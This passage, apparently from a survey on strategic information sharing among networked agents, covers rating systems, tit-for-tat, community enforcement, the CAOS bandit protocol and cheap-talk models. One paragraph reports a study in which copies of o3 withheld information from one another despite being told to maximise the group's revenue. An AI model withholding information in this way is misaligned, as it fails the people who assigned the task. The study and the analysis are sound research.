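The same calculation works for a star with any number of leaves *L*, if *L* is at least 3 and δ = 1. Let *y* be the total that the leaves send to the centre. In the best plan the centre breaks even, so it sends out 4*y*/(1 + *y*) in all, divided equally among the leaves. Its benefit and cost cancel, and welfare is what the leaves gain minus what they send:

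16*Ly*/(*L* + (*L* + 4)*y*) − *y*.

This is largest when *y* = 3*L*/(*L* + 4). The centre then sends 3/(*L* + 1) to each leaf, and welfare is 9*L*/(*L* + 4). The optimum is *L* + 1, so the price of stability is

(*L* + 1)(*L* + 4)/(9*L*).

| Leaves | Centre sends to each leaf | Optimal welfare | Best sustainable welfare | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.86 | 1.04 |
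| 9 | 0.30 | 10 | 6.23 | 1.60 |
| 99 | 0.03 | 100 | 8.65 | 11.56 |

The ratio grows without limit because no amount of information is worth more than 4 to the centre. The centre will therefore never send more than 4 units in total, no matter how many leaves depend on it, and welfare stays below 9. On a ring of 100 agents, which has almost the same number of links, the price of stability is 1.

Agents on the star lose more when they are less patient. With three leaves, the price of stability rises to 1.09 at δ = 0.8 and 1.28 at δ = 0.5, while on the ring it stays at 1 for both values.

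The star does badly because the sender bears a separate cost for each copy. If the centre could post a unit once where every leaf could read it, the centre's cost would be 1 and its benefit 2, however many leaves there were. The model therefore fits phone calls and radio transmissions to individual receivers better than a shared web page.

### When unequal degree does harm

The optimum is unsustainable when too many agents depend on the same few neighbours, not whenever an agent has many neighbours. In the sensor example, each agent must receive one unit at the optimum, and no agent will send more than 2δ units. A group of agents can therefore get what it needs only if 2δ times the number of distinct neighbours its members have is at least the size of the group. A standard theorem about flows shows that the optimum is sustainable if every group meets this condition. With δ = 1, the optimum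 is unsustainable on a star with three or more leaves, because they all share one neighbour, which will send at most two units.

A star with eight leaves has a price of stability of 1.5. Adding four links that join the leaves in pairs lets each leaf get 7/8 of a unit from its partner and 1/8 from the centre, and send back the same amounts. Every agent then sends and receives one unit, and the optimum is sustainable for δ ≥ 1/2, although the centre still has four times as many neighbours as any other agent. Under ratings, an added link can never lower the best sustainable welfare, because the agents can leave it unused. An added link can lower it when neighbours free-ride on each other's efforts.

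Xu and colleagues give a simpler condition based on degree alone. Let *b*(*d*) be the benefit of receiving a full unit from each of *d* neighbours. They state in Proposition 2 that the price of stability is 1 if no agent has more than *d̄* neighbours, where *d̄* solves δ*b*(*d̄*) = *d̄*. In the sensor example with δ = 1, *b*(3) = 3, so *d̄* is 3. But the four-agent star has a highest degree of 3 and a price of stability of 1.04, which contradicts the proposition.

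The proof assumes that at the optimum everyone sends as much as possible to every neighbour. This holds only if a unit from the last neighbour is worth at least the cost of sending it. In the example, agents want only one unit in total, so the assumption holds only for agents with a single neighbour. If the error of a single reading is 16 instead of 4, agents want three units, and the proposition holds up to degree 3. The centre of a star of four then sends 3 units and gets a benefit of 12. If δ = 1, the optimum on such a star is sustainable with up to twelve leaves. The number of dependants a hub can serve therefore depends on the value of the information relative to the cost of sending it.

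The paper also reports simulations of scale-free networks, in which most agents have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. The price of stability was between 1.00 and 1.03 when the modules made no errors, and at most 1.05 when they were wrong 10 per cent of the time. These losses are small compared with those on large stars. One likely reason is that many of a hub's neighbours in these networks are also linked to other agents. But the paper doesn't give the network sizes or the discount factor for these simulations. The parameter that controls how rare hubs are runs from 2 to 8, and at the higher values there are hardly any hubs. Losses were highest at 2 and 3, the more demanding cases.

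Agents that learn by trial and error also seem to treat hubs and leaves differently. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) simulates ten agents on a scale-free network who repeatedly choose whether to give up some of their own payoff to help each other. The paper compares one hub with one leaf, and the two ended up with different rules for rating others.

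### Ratings compared with tit-for-tat

The best-known way to reward sharing with sharing is tit-for-tat, in which an agent sends to a neighbour only if that neighbour sent something in the previous period. It needs no modules or ratings, because each agent uses only its own experience. However, an agent that withholds from one of its *d* neighbours loses only what that neighbour sends. It still gets most of its information from the others, and the information it loses is what it values least.

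Suppose that everyone has *d* neighbours and sends 1/*d* to each. An agent that withholds from one neighbour saves 1/*d* now and loses 2/(2*d* − 1) in the next period. Tit-for-tat therefore sustains the optimum only if δ is at least 1 − 1/(2*d*). If the whole neighbourhood can see ratings, δ need only be at least 1/2 for any *d*, because an agent that withholds from one neighbour loses what it gets from all of them. The last column of the table shows the loss under tit-for-tat at δ = 1/2, when agents reduce what they send until the threat is strong enough to deter withholding.

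| Neighbours per agent | Discount factor needed with ratings | Discount factor needed with tit-for-tat | Ratio of optimal to sustainable welfare, tit-for-tat, δ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 1.32 |

A harsher threat between two agents, such as never sending again after one offence, wouldn't help because it imposes the same condition. But having many neighbours weakens tit-for-tat only if agents spread their sharing among them, so agents can avoid the problem by using fewer links. On a ring of four, if agents 1 and 2 share only with each other and agents 3 and 4 do the same, each exchanges a full unit with one partner, and tit-for-tat needs only δ = 1/2.

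Xu and colleagues prove that ratings can sustain any plan that tit-for-tat can. On the star of four with perfectly patient agents, the ratio is 1.04 under ratings and about 1.24 under tit-for-tat if the centre treats all leaves alike.

Tit-for-tat also becomes weaker when agents meet each neighbour less often. *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* (Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed, 2014) studies sensors that pair up at random with one neighbour at a time. If the sensors can't use the past to predict what a neighbour will do, each does best by always refusing to share. The paper proposes a gradual form of tit-for-tat. Each sensor keeps a private score between 0.1 and 1 for each neighbour, which rises when the neighbour shares and falls when it refuses. The sensor shares when the expected benefit, divided by the cost of sending, is above a threshold divided by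 the neighbour's score.

With the values in the paper's simulation, the threshold is 1.2, so an agent shares with a neighbour who has a perfect score if the benefit is at least 1.2 times the cost. If the neighbour has the minimum score, the benefit must be at least 12 times the cost. The minimum score stops a long series of refusals from ending cooperation for ever.

Yu and colleagues simulated one network of 20 agents. The protocol did about as well as constant sharing when sending caused a small loss in payoff, about as well as no sharing when the loss was large, and slightly worse than the better of the two at levels in between. They also prove that the group does better with the protocol than with constant sharing once the loss is large enough. This is a weak test, because constant sharing is wasteful when the loss is that large.

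To simplify the calculation, the agents in this model assume that they will be paired with their current neighbour in every future period. Without this assumption, an agent would care less about its reputation with any one neighbour as its number of neighbours grew. If a benefit is worth twice its cost and two agents meet in a given period with probability *p*, the threat of losing all future exchange with each other sustains cooperation only if δ is at least 1/(1 + *p*). This is 0.5 for agents who always meet, but 0.9 in a clique of ten where everyone meets one other agent at random. In the game studied in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), no two agents meet more than once, so tit-for-tat is impossible and selfish agents help only if others will reward them for it.

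### Networks that grow

Newcomers have no ratings, and the modules have no recommendations for them, so nobody has a reason to share with them or to expect anything from them. Xu and colleagues let the system restart from time to time, so that the modules draw up a new plan for the current network and reset all ratings. But a restart also wipes out punishments. If the system restarts with probability ρ in each period, an agent's future rewards count for less, and the condition for sharing becomes (1 − ρ) × δ × *B* ≥ *C*. (Their Proposition 4 says that more frequent restarts raise the welfare that ratings can sustain on the existing network, but its proof shows that they lower it or leave it the same.)

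The simulated network starts with 50 agents, and any two are linked with probability 0.2. A new agent joins with probability 0.1 in each period, and δ is 0.4. The ratio of optimal to achieved welfare was 1.35 when the system restarted once every 200 periods on average, 1.18 at once every 25, and 1.41 at about once every 7. Restarting once every 25 periods was the best choice, and it means that two or three newcomers typically wait for the next restart.

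### What people and AI agents do

*Resource sharing in technologically defined social networks* (Shirado, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2019) provides experimental evidence that people reciprocate with each neighbour separately, although its players gave up nothing by sharing. The experiment placed 600 people in 30 networks of 20. In each of 15 rounds, players had 30 units of spare Wi-Fi capacity, which they couldn't use themselves but could divide among their neighbours, who valued it. They saw only their own exchanges. On average, players who received more from a neighbour than they gave in one round gave that neighbour more in the next, and those who received less gave less.

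Players in denser networks received the same amount on average, but it was spread more evenly. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.074 when players could reach somewhat more distant neighbours. Extending their reach by the same amount again lowered it by only another 0.022, which could be due to chance. Players did best if they had many neighbours who each had few neighbours of their own. The centre of a star is in this position, but it is the worst position in the sensor example.

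*Exchange of Services in Networks* (2015) models agents who each divide a fixed amount of a resource among their neighbours, and defines an agent's exchange ratio as what it receives per unit it gives. If three leaves are each linked only to a centre and every agent has one unit to give, the centre receives 3 units and each leaf receives a third of a unit. *On the Efficiency of Sharing Economy Networks* (2017) shows that in such markets the agents with the lowest ratio are never linked to each other, and that their neighbours have the highest ratio. The leaves' dependence is an advantage to the centre when everyone has a fixed surplus to give away, but a burden when each copy leaves the sender worse off and the sender can choose how many to make. However, agents who get very little back may stop taking part. *Reciprocity-driven Sparse Network Formation* (2017) notes that rational agents with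 a ratio far below 1 have little reason to contribute unless their links or resources change.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, five of them from 2025, in four games where each player gains by not cooperating. They instructed the models to maximize their own points, and rescaled the results so that 0 means nobody cooperates and 1 means everyone does. The average was 0.07 in a single round, and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. When players changed partners every round but could see their new partner's last three rounds, the average was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

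In theory, the agents could have sustained full cooperation in all the repeated versions. They used the record to punish defection, refusing to cooperate 80 to 100 per cent of the time when a partner had just defected. But they didn't reward a good record, since they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. The test had no fixed network, and it doesn't show how the models would respond to a rating system that recommended specific actions, as Xu and colleagues' system does.

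AI agents sometimes withhold information even when sending it is free. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of the same model tasks that required information held by the other copies, and told them to maximize the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 model completed 17 per cent of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. Both models reached more than 90 per cent when software answered every request, but stayed below 20 per cent when software made the requests and the models had to answer them.

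Answering didn't change an agent's own payoff, so both sharing and silence were equilibria even in a single round. A small payment for each truthful answer made sharing strictly better and improved the results of the models that had withheld information. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent without any payment, so not all language models withhold information in this way. All eight models in this study date from 2025 or earlier.

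### What the ratings take for granted

The results for ratings depend on modules that agents can't tamper with and that usually detect correctly whether their agent has sent what it should. A module must also check the quality of the information, since an agent could otherwise save effort by sending something useless.

The modules also need accurate figures for how much each agent benefits, and agents have a reason to understate this. When agents are perfectly patient, the centre of the star only breaks even under the best plan. If it could get its module to use a figure 10 per cent below its true benefit, the plan would require it to send only that lower amount, and it would keep the difference.

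Without trusted modules, agents would have to rely on each other's reports about who has shared. *Gossip Agents* (2026) studies learning agents that rate one another and broadcast their ratings over an adjustable distance, from keeping them private to telling everyone.

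## Who learns of a defection

Trusted rating modules carry the news of a defection to everyone who needs it. Without them, an agent that cheats one neighbour can go on dealing with the others until they hear about it. The amount of cooperation a group can sustain then depends on how fast the news reaches the cheat's other partners, and on whether those who know have a reason to tell. (The worked figures below are original calculations from the models' formulas, except where a source is named.)

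### Punishment that spreads among strangers

News of a defection travels worst among strangers who meet at random and don't recognise each other. Kandori, in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), showed that such a community can sustain cooperation even if each agent knows only its own experience. Everyone cooperates until somebody defects against them, and from then on defects against everyone they meet. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain that these defections spread the news.

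Suppose four agents pair off at random in every period. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, while the cooperator loses something. An agent that cheats gets 2 in the first period, and its victim then starts defecting too. In the next period, the cheat meets its victim with probability 1/3 and gets nothing. Otherwise the cheat and the victim each meet one of the two agents who still cooperate, the cheat gets 2 again, and after that nobody cooperates. Cheating is no better than cooperating if the discount factor is at least 0.69. For two agents who always meet each other, the threshold is only 0.5, because the cheat's next partner is always its victim.

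Victims must also be willing to spread the defection by defecting against others. In a large and patient community, a victim may prefer to keep cooperating, since each time it defects it hastens a collapse that will hurt it too. To address this, Ellison (1994) made the punishment milder by having everyone return to cooperating when a randomly timed public signal appears. If the signal comes at the right rate, the threat still deters cheating, but victims gain less from delaying the collapse.

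The scheme is fragile because a mistake looks the same as a defection. If each choice goes wrong by accident one time in a hundred, a group of four makes its first mistake after about 25 periods on average, and a group of a hundred after fewer than two. That one mistake ends cooperation for good unless a signal restores it. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* notes that the classic models leave out such errors. *Seeking Relationship Support* adds that real communities last, so they can't be relying on the threat of a general breakdown. Kandori's other main result avoids the breakdown by giving each agent a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with its behaviour. The ratings of Xu and colleagues are labels of this kind.

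### Shared neighbours as support

Agents who know each other can confine punishment to the part of the network near the defection. *Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) studies favours between people who need each other too rarely for any pair to sustain the exchange on its own. People still do favours if they would lose several relationships at once by refusing.

Suppose that a person gives up 1.5 by doing a favour and that each relationship is worth 1 in future favours. If Ann and Bob know only each other, Ann saves 1.5 by refusing Bob and loses 1, so she refuses. Now suppose that both also exchange favours with Carol. If Ann refuses Bob, they stop dealing with each other and Ann has only Carol left. She would then save 1.5 and lose 1 by refusing Carol, so Carol can't count on her. Bob is in the same position. All three relationships end, so Ann would lose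 2 by refusing Bob, and she does the favour. The threat is credible because the relationships with Carol couldn't survive without the one between Ann and Bob.

A ring of four also deters refusals at these values, since everyone has two relationships to lose. But if Ann does refuse, the collapse spreads round the ring to the person opposite her, who never dealt with her. Jackson and colleagues find that when a pattern of exchange can be enforced locally and survives renegotiation, any two people who exchange favours must have a friend in common. If everyone has the same costs and benefits, the resulting networks are "social quilts", cliques joined in a tree-like pattern. Two triangles that share only Carol make a small quilt. If Ann's refusal destroys one triangle, Carol still has two relationships in the other, so that one survives.

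The paper also finds that many favour-exchange links in 75 rural Indian villages have this kind of support. That fits the theory, but friends of friends also tend to become friends for other reasons.

More friends don't always make the threat of losing one stronger. In *Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (Çelebi 2024), people can turn to several partners for the same favour, so each partner is easier to replace and losing one may matter less.

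### What a pair, a triangle and a clique can sustain

In the quilt model everybody sees a refusal, so a common friend matters only because the agent who refuses can lose that friendship too. Ali and Miller (2013) drop this assumption in *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*. Each link is a partnership between two agents who meet at random times, and nobody else sees when they meet or what they do. At each meeting the partners agree on the stakes, φ, and then each chooses to work or shirk. If both work, each gets φ. An agent who shirks while the other works gets φ + φ², so the temptation to shirk grows faster than the reward for working. Higher stakes always raise welfare as long as both work, so there is no social optimum to compare with, and Ali and Miller measure cooperation by the highest stakes at which agents still work.

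Suppose partners meet once per unit of time on average and the discount rate is 1 per unit of time. Future meetings with one partner are then worth φ in total today. An agent in a pair gets φ now and φ later by working, or φ + φ² now and nothing later by shirking. Working is at least as good if φ² ≤ φ, so the stakes φ can't exceed 1 if agents are to work.

In a triangle, Ann has two partnerships to lose, worth 2φ. If Carol saw at once what Ann did to Bob, the stakes φ could rise to 2 before Ann gained by shirking. But Carol doesn't see it, and under contagious punishment she stops working only after Bob shirks at their next meeting. Ann reaches Carol before Bob does half the time, and after discounting, that chance is worth a third of an immediate gain. Ann's total from shirking is therefore 4/3 × (φ + φ²), and her total from working is 3φ. Both equal 3.75 when φ = 1.25, so the stakes can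 rise only to 1.25.

The formulas in the paper give the following limits for other networks.

| Network | Partners per agent | Highest stakes | Highest stakes if everyone saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Star of four | 3 (centre), 1 (leaf) | 1.00 | 1 |
| Ring of four | 2 | 1.08 | 2 |
| Triangle | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Clique of four | 3 | 1.50 | 3 |
| Clique of ten | 9 | 2.92 | 9 |

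The star does no better than a pair because news of a leaf's defection doesn't affect the leaf, which has no other partner, and news of the centre's defection can't travel between leaves. A ring of four does only slightly better than a pair, since the news must pass through two agents to reach the defector's other neighbour. On a very long ring the advantage disappears. In the clique of ten, agents can cheat so many partners before the news spreads that they reach less than a third of what full visibility would allow.

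Partners who meet more often need the network less. An agent in the triangle has two meetings per unit of time, and its partnerships are worth 2.5 in total. If both meetings were with the same partner, the pair could sustain stakes of 2 and the partnership would be worth 4.

Ali and Miller prove that, if nobody has more than *d* partners, no network does better than separate cliques of *d* + 1 agents. In such a clique, each agent's partners are also one another's partners, so news of a defection takes the shortest possible routes. The result covers only arrangements in which the stakes and choices on each link stay the same while everyone cooperates. The 2013 draft breaks off partway through the proof of one lemma, but the missing step is short. Separate cliques are poor for learning, though, because a discovery in one clique never reaches another.

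An agent's best position changes when everyone benefits from its effort but only some see it. In *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2013) studies groups in which agents see another's action either perfectly or not at all. He shows that the simplest threat, to stop contributing for good after seeing someone else stop, supports as much cooperation as any other threat.

Suppose four agents each contribute *x* per period at a cost of *x*, which gives every other agent √*x*. Links determine only who sees whom, and the discount factor is 0.4. An agent who stops contributing loses its neighbours' contributions one period later, those of their neighbours two periods later, and so on. In a clique each agent can sustain a contribution of 1.44, and on a ring 0.92. On a star the centre can sustain 0.97 and each leaf 0.65, because two of the other three agents take an extra period to learn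 that a leaf has stopped contributing. The optimal contribution is 2.25 on every network. This matches Wolitzky's general result that an agent's centrality in the network of who sees whom determines how much it contributes.

Wolitzky also finds that larger groups typically cooperate more in providing pure public goods, and smaller groups more in providing goods that members divide among themselves. When one more person can enjoy a good without reducing anyone else's benefit, each member of a larger group has more contributions to lose. In a correction to the paper, Wolitzky (2014) added a condition to the main theorem. The condition is met if, whenever one agent benefits from another's action, everyone on a shortest path between them also benefits. The example above meets this condition.

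### Why victims may keep quiet

Contagious punishment hurts the innocent, since Bob shirks on Carol because of what Ann did. It seems better for Bob to tell Carol what Ann did, so that the two can shun Ann and keep working together. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, study whether Bob would do this. They use the same partnerships, but let partners talk before choosing how hard to work. Agents can hide past meetings but can't invent or alter them.

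If agents had to reveal everything, the triangle could sustain stakes of 2 with permanent exclusion as the punishment. If agents can hide their own cheating but innocent ones tell the truth, the limit is 1.25, because Ann could cheat Bob and might still reach Carol before he does. But at stakes of 1.25, Bob won't tell the truth. Suppose Ann has cheated him and he then meets Carol, who doesn't know. If he tells her, both will shun Ann forever, and Bob and Carol can sustain stakes of only 1 as a pair. Telling her is therefore worth 2 to Bob, 1 now and 1 later. If he says nothing, Carol works at stakes of 1.25, and Bob can shirk and get 1.25 + 1.25² = 2.81.

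Bob would keep quiet at any stakes above 1, so permanent exclusion does no better than a pair. He is willing to punish Ann, but once she is gone for good, he no longer risks losing her cooperation by cheating Carol. Ali and Miller prove the same limit for permanent exclusion on incomplete networks, where each partnership can do no better than the two agents could alone. Even if the person who reports is rewarded, neither partner can earn more than in its best arrangement as a pair, provided agents play symmetrically while everyone cooperates.

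If Ann's exclusion is temporary, Bob has a reason not to cheat Carol, because he wants to be in good standing when Ann returns and cheating would put that at risk. In Ali and Miller's construction, each agent has its own public clock that rings at random times, and a guilty agent returns to good standing when its clock rings. Only the first victim spreads the news. The clocks must be separate, because otherwise a cheat would never have to wait while others were already cooperating again. When Ali and Miller let everyone return at the same moment, the construction did no better than a pair.

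They prove that some arrangement of this kind beats permanent exclusion if *r* < 2λ(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of agents, λ the rate at which partners meet and *r* the discount rate. At the values used above, a clique of four is enough. For three agents they give a different construction, in which a guilty agent earns readmission by working while an innocent partner shirks. It supports stakes at least as high as the 1.25 that contagious punishment supports here. They haven't extended it to larger groups, where agents may not agree on who is guilty.

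Public meeting times would also solve the problem. If Carol knows that Ann and Bob met, and each could prove what happened, then silence is evidence that something went wrong, and permanent exclusion works. Partners could make their meeting times public by, for example, signing and time-stamping a record in a public repository before they deal with each other. But if Ann and Bob can prove only that they met, both would prefer to testify that the meeting went well.

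Ali and Miller cite case studies of traders, farmers and ranchers in which gossip supports cooperation and communities commonly forgive offenders. Their model gives a reason to forgive besides the risk of punishing mistakes.

### CAOS: access to results as the only reward

Agents who explore the same options can punish a defector by no longer telling it what they find. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) uses this punishment as the only incentive in its protocol, CAOS (Collaborating Agents with Optimistic Stopping). In each of *T* rounds of a bandit problem, *m* agents each choose one of *K* options with unknown average rewards. They can't pay each other or sign contracts. Agents can verify reported choices and rewards, for example because the environment signs them, but each agent is free to withhold its own. The motivating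 examples are hospitals running trials and AI agents doing similar tasks for different users.

CAOS starts from an ordinary learning algorithm that tells each member of a group which option to try. Before each round, every member calculates what it can expect to earn by staying and by continuing alone. The calculation is optimistic because it looks for the largest subgroup whose members would all prefer to stay, and assumes that this subgroup does stay. A member who gains nothing by staying leaves permanently. The others go through these steps:

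1. Each member tries the option that the algorithm assigned to it and sees its reward.
2. Each tells the others which option it tried, but not the reward.
3. Each checks these reports and drops anyone who tried a different option or didn't report.
4. Those who passed the check exchange their rewards.
5. Each forwards all the rewards it has just received to the others who passed.

Suppose an untested option is likely to earn 0.2 less this round than a familiar one. If members exchanged rewards before checking each other's choices, an agent could pick the familiar option, keep the extra 0.2, collect everyone else's results and leave. Checking choices first lets the group withhold its results from an agent that takes the 0.2. The check has to come first because the group has nothing else to withhold.

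Forwarding keeps everyone's information the same. Without it, an agent could send its result to one member but not another. The two would then have different beliefs about the options, and might disagree about what the algorithm recommends or who should stay. An agent who has already tried its assigned option can't gain by withholding the result, since sending it carries no penalty and the agent can still decide to leave in the next round. Barnea and colleagues prove that everyone following CAOS is a Nash equilibrium.

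They also prove that if the algorithm gives every member the same option in each round, each agent's expected regret under CAOS is no higher than it would be if everyone obeyed the algorithm. With the kind of algorithm that Celis and Salehi's agents use, regret per agent grows roughly as *K* log *T*/(*m*Δ) plus a term for trying every option at least once, where Δ is the gap between the best option and the others. Apart from that last term, regret per agent is proportional to 1/*m*, as in Celis and Salehi's cliques.

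The guarantee is weaker if the algorithm gives members different tasks, because the guarantee then compares each agent with whichever agent is worst off in each round. In an example from the paper, an agent exploring alone has a regret of *R*. An algorithm for ten agents picks one victim at random, who has a regret of 2*R*, while the others have 2*R*/9 each. The average is only 0.4*R*, but the victim would do better alone and leaves. The algorithm picks a new victim, who also leaves, and eventually everyone explores alone with a regret of *R*. The algorithm must therefore spread the burden fairly as well as keep the average low. A version that assigns different options to different agents and gradually eliminates the bad ones spreads the burden fairly enough, and its regret also falls in proportion to 1/*m*.

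Two bad equilibria exist alongside CAOS. In one, every agent explores alone and shares nothing. Nobody gains by sharing, since nobody would respond. In the other, one agent explores and sends its results to everyone, while the others contribute nothing. The explorer gains nothing by withholding its results, because the free-riders have none to share and wouldn't start exploring in response. If agents are already in one of these equilibria, they need some way to switch to CAOS together.

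Barnea and colleagues also give a version that remains an equilibrium after somebody has deviated. At the start of each round, every agent reports whether it knows of any past deviation, and if anyone does, everyone explores alone from then on. They show that at least two agents know of every deviation, so neither can hide it if the other reports it. But both might prefer to hide it. Ali and Miller point out that when a cheater and a victim make simultaneous announcements, honesty is an equilibrium only because each expects the other to be honest, and both would lie if revealing the evidence had even a tiny cost. The same objection seems to apply here. This version is also fragile in the same way as contagious punishment, because one lost message can end the collaboration for everybody.

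### If agents could hear only their neighbours

CAOS assumes that every agent can message every other. Barnea and colleagues don't analyse networks in which agents hear only from their neighbours, so what follows is inferred from the protocol, not proved.

On a ring, neighbours could still exclude a cheat, because everything an agent learns from others comes through its two neighbours, and both can check its choice before they send anything. Keeping everyone's information the same is harder. Within a round, a result reaches only the finder's neighbours, in step 4, and their neighbours, in step 5, so agents on a ring of 100 would hold different evidence at any moment. An agent that saw a neighbour make an unexpected choice couldn't tell whether the neighbour had cheated or had responded correctly to news that hadn't reached the agent yet. Laclau's clique members have a similar problem when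 they see that somebody slacked but not who.

Agents could solve this by ignoring each result until it has had time to reach the whole group, so that they all act on the same, slightly old evidence. On a ring of 100 agents, the delay would be about 50 rounds, which matters little in a task of 10,000 rounds but is half the length of a task of 100.

Waiting doesn't help if an agent refuses to pass messages on. On a star, leaves learn about each other only through the centre, which could withhold a leaf's results and claim that the leaf had sent nothing. Signatures can prove that a result is genuine, but not that an agent never received it. On a ring or in a clique, a result can take another route if a single agent blocks it. Both networks meet Benso's condition for repeated games, that the network stays connected after any one agent is removed.

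Nava reports that in repeated games generally, the network usually does not affect whether agents can enforce cooperation if they interact often enough. If the same holds for shared exploration, hearing only from neighbours would do the most harm in short tasks, where a defector can finish before the other agents find out.

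## How much neighbours reveal, in messages and in actions

The agents in CAOS can withhold a result but can't falsify one. Most messages come without that guarantee. A sales manager who tells the factory that demand will be strong may believe it, or may just want more stock in the warehouse. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because they cost nothing to send, nobody can check them and they don't bind the sender. How much truth passes along a link then depends on how far the two agents' interests diverge, and also on their other links. (The worked figures below are original calculations from the models' formulas, except where a source is named.)

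### When a biased sender tells the truth

*Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013) studies agents whose preferred actions depend on an unknown number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each agent privately receives one signal, which is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. The agents send each other messages, and then each chooses an action. Agent *i* wants everyone's action, including its own, to be close to θ + *b*ᵢ, and its loss is the sum of the squared distances. Everybody knows each agent's bias, *b*ᵢ.

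An agent that holds *m* signals, *l* of them ones, estimates θ at (*l* + 1)/(*m* + 2). If *k* others honestly report their signals to a listener, the listener holds *k* + 1 signals including its own, so changing one of these messages from 0 to 1 raises the listener's action by 1/(*k* + 3).

Suppose the sender's bias is 0.11 higher than the listener's, and the sender has received a 0. If it reports this honestly, the listener's action will on average be 0.11 lower than the sender would like. If the sender is the only informant, reporting a 1 instead raises the action by 0.25, to 0.14 too high. That is worse than 0.11 too low, so the sender tells the truth. If the listener has a second honest informant, the lie raises the action by only 0.2, to 0.09 too high, which the sender prefers to 0.11 too low. The listener knows this and ignores the message.

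A lie pays when it moves the listener by less than twice the difference in bias. A sender is therefore honest with a listener only if

|*b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ| ≤ 1/(2(*k* + 3)),

where *k* counts all the listener's honest informants, including the sender.

| Honest informants | Effect of one message on the listener's action | Largest bias difference at which senders are honest | Variance of the listener's remaining error |
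|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.071 | 0.024 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.042 | 0.014 |

An added link can therefore be worthless. If the listener in the example gains a friend who shares its bias and always tells it the truth, the biased sender stops being credible, so the listener still has only one honest informant.

For the same reason, outsiders find it hard to inform large groups of like-minded agents. Suppose a group of twelve and a group of four have biases that differ by 0.05, and everyone is honest within their own group. With this difference, a listener can have at most seven honest informants if any of them are outsiders. Each member of the small group already has three, so they can also learn from four members of the large group. Each member of the large group already has eleven, so no outsider can credibly tell them anything.

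The variance of a listener's error, 1/(6(*k* + 3)), falls more slowly as *k* grows, so it also matters how evenly honest messages are spread. In an example from the paper, five agents have evenly spaced biases. In one equilibrium the other four all report to the middle agent, and in another the middle agent reports to three of them. The variances add up to 0.246 in the first and 0.236 in the second, so every agent is better off in the second, even though it has three honest links instead of four.

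### One message for several listeners

A sender who must tell several listeners the same thing can be honest even when it would lie to each of them separately. Suppose the sender's bias is 0 and its two listeners have biases of −1 and 1.2. The sender would like to push the first listener's action up and the second's down, but any lie moves both in the same direction. The gain from one nearly cancels the loss from the other, so honesty is best.

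With a public message like this, an additional informant can make the sender more honest, the opposite of its effect in private. If the second listener's bias is 1.4 instead of 1.2, the sender gains by understating its signal, because lowering that listener's action helps it more than pushing the other listener's action further away hurts it. If someone else also honestly informs the second listener, the sender's message moves that listener less, and the gain no longer outweighs the harm. Galeotti and colleagues show that for two groups of equal size, public messages do better than private ones when the conflict between the groups is moderate. When the conflict is strong, agents are no longer honest in public, and private messages do better because agents can still inform their own group.

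Hagenbach and Koessler (2009), in *Strategic Communication Networks* (a working paper published as a journal article in 2010), reach a different answer about what limits honesty. Their agents also have biases, but each cares only about its own action, which it wants to keep close to both its ideal and the others' actions. The unknown number is the sum of everyone's independent private signals. A signal therefore moves a listener's estimate by the same amount whatever else the listener has heard, so the number of other informants the listener has does not affect honesty.

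What matters is whom else the sender tells. In a group of *n* agents, a sender with *r* listeners is honest with all of them if, for every subset of *r*′ of these listeners, their average bias differs from the sender's by at most

*c* × (*n* − 1 − α*r*′)/(*n* − 1 − α*r*).

Here α is the weight agents put on staying close to the others, and *c* is larger when a signal matters more. In the paper's four-agent example, α is 1/2 and *c* is 3. Suppose the sender's bias is 0 and the other three agents have biases of −4.1, 3.8 and 4.1. Each differs from the sender's by more than 3, so the sender would lie to any of them if that agent were its only listener. With three listeners, the limit for lying to just one rises to 5. The limit is 4 for lying to two and 3 for lying to all three, and the sender is within all of these limits. Lying to one listener would now put that listener out of step with the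 other two, and the sender out of step with at least one of them. Lying to all three gains nothing, because their biases partly cancel.

Hagenbach and Koessler show that adding links that carry truthful messages always raises total welfare. However, when a sender informs more agents, those it still leaves out are worse off, because the informed agents respond to information they lack.

An agent should therefore care about the listener's other sources only when their information overlaps with its own. If ten people give their impressions of the same restaurant, the tenth adds little, but if ten departments each report their own budget, the tenth figure is as important as the first.

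### When to stop listening and act

Even honest messages take time to travel, and an agent may choose to act before they all arrive. *Dynamics of information exchange in endogenous social networks* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2014) models agents who each have a private signal about an unknown number and make one irreversible choice, whose payoff is a constant minus the squared error. Before choosing, an agent can wait for rounds of communication in which neighbours pass on every signal they hold, labelled with its source. Agents discount the future, so a later payoff is worth less to them. After choosing, an agent collects no more signals but still passes on those it has.

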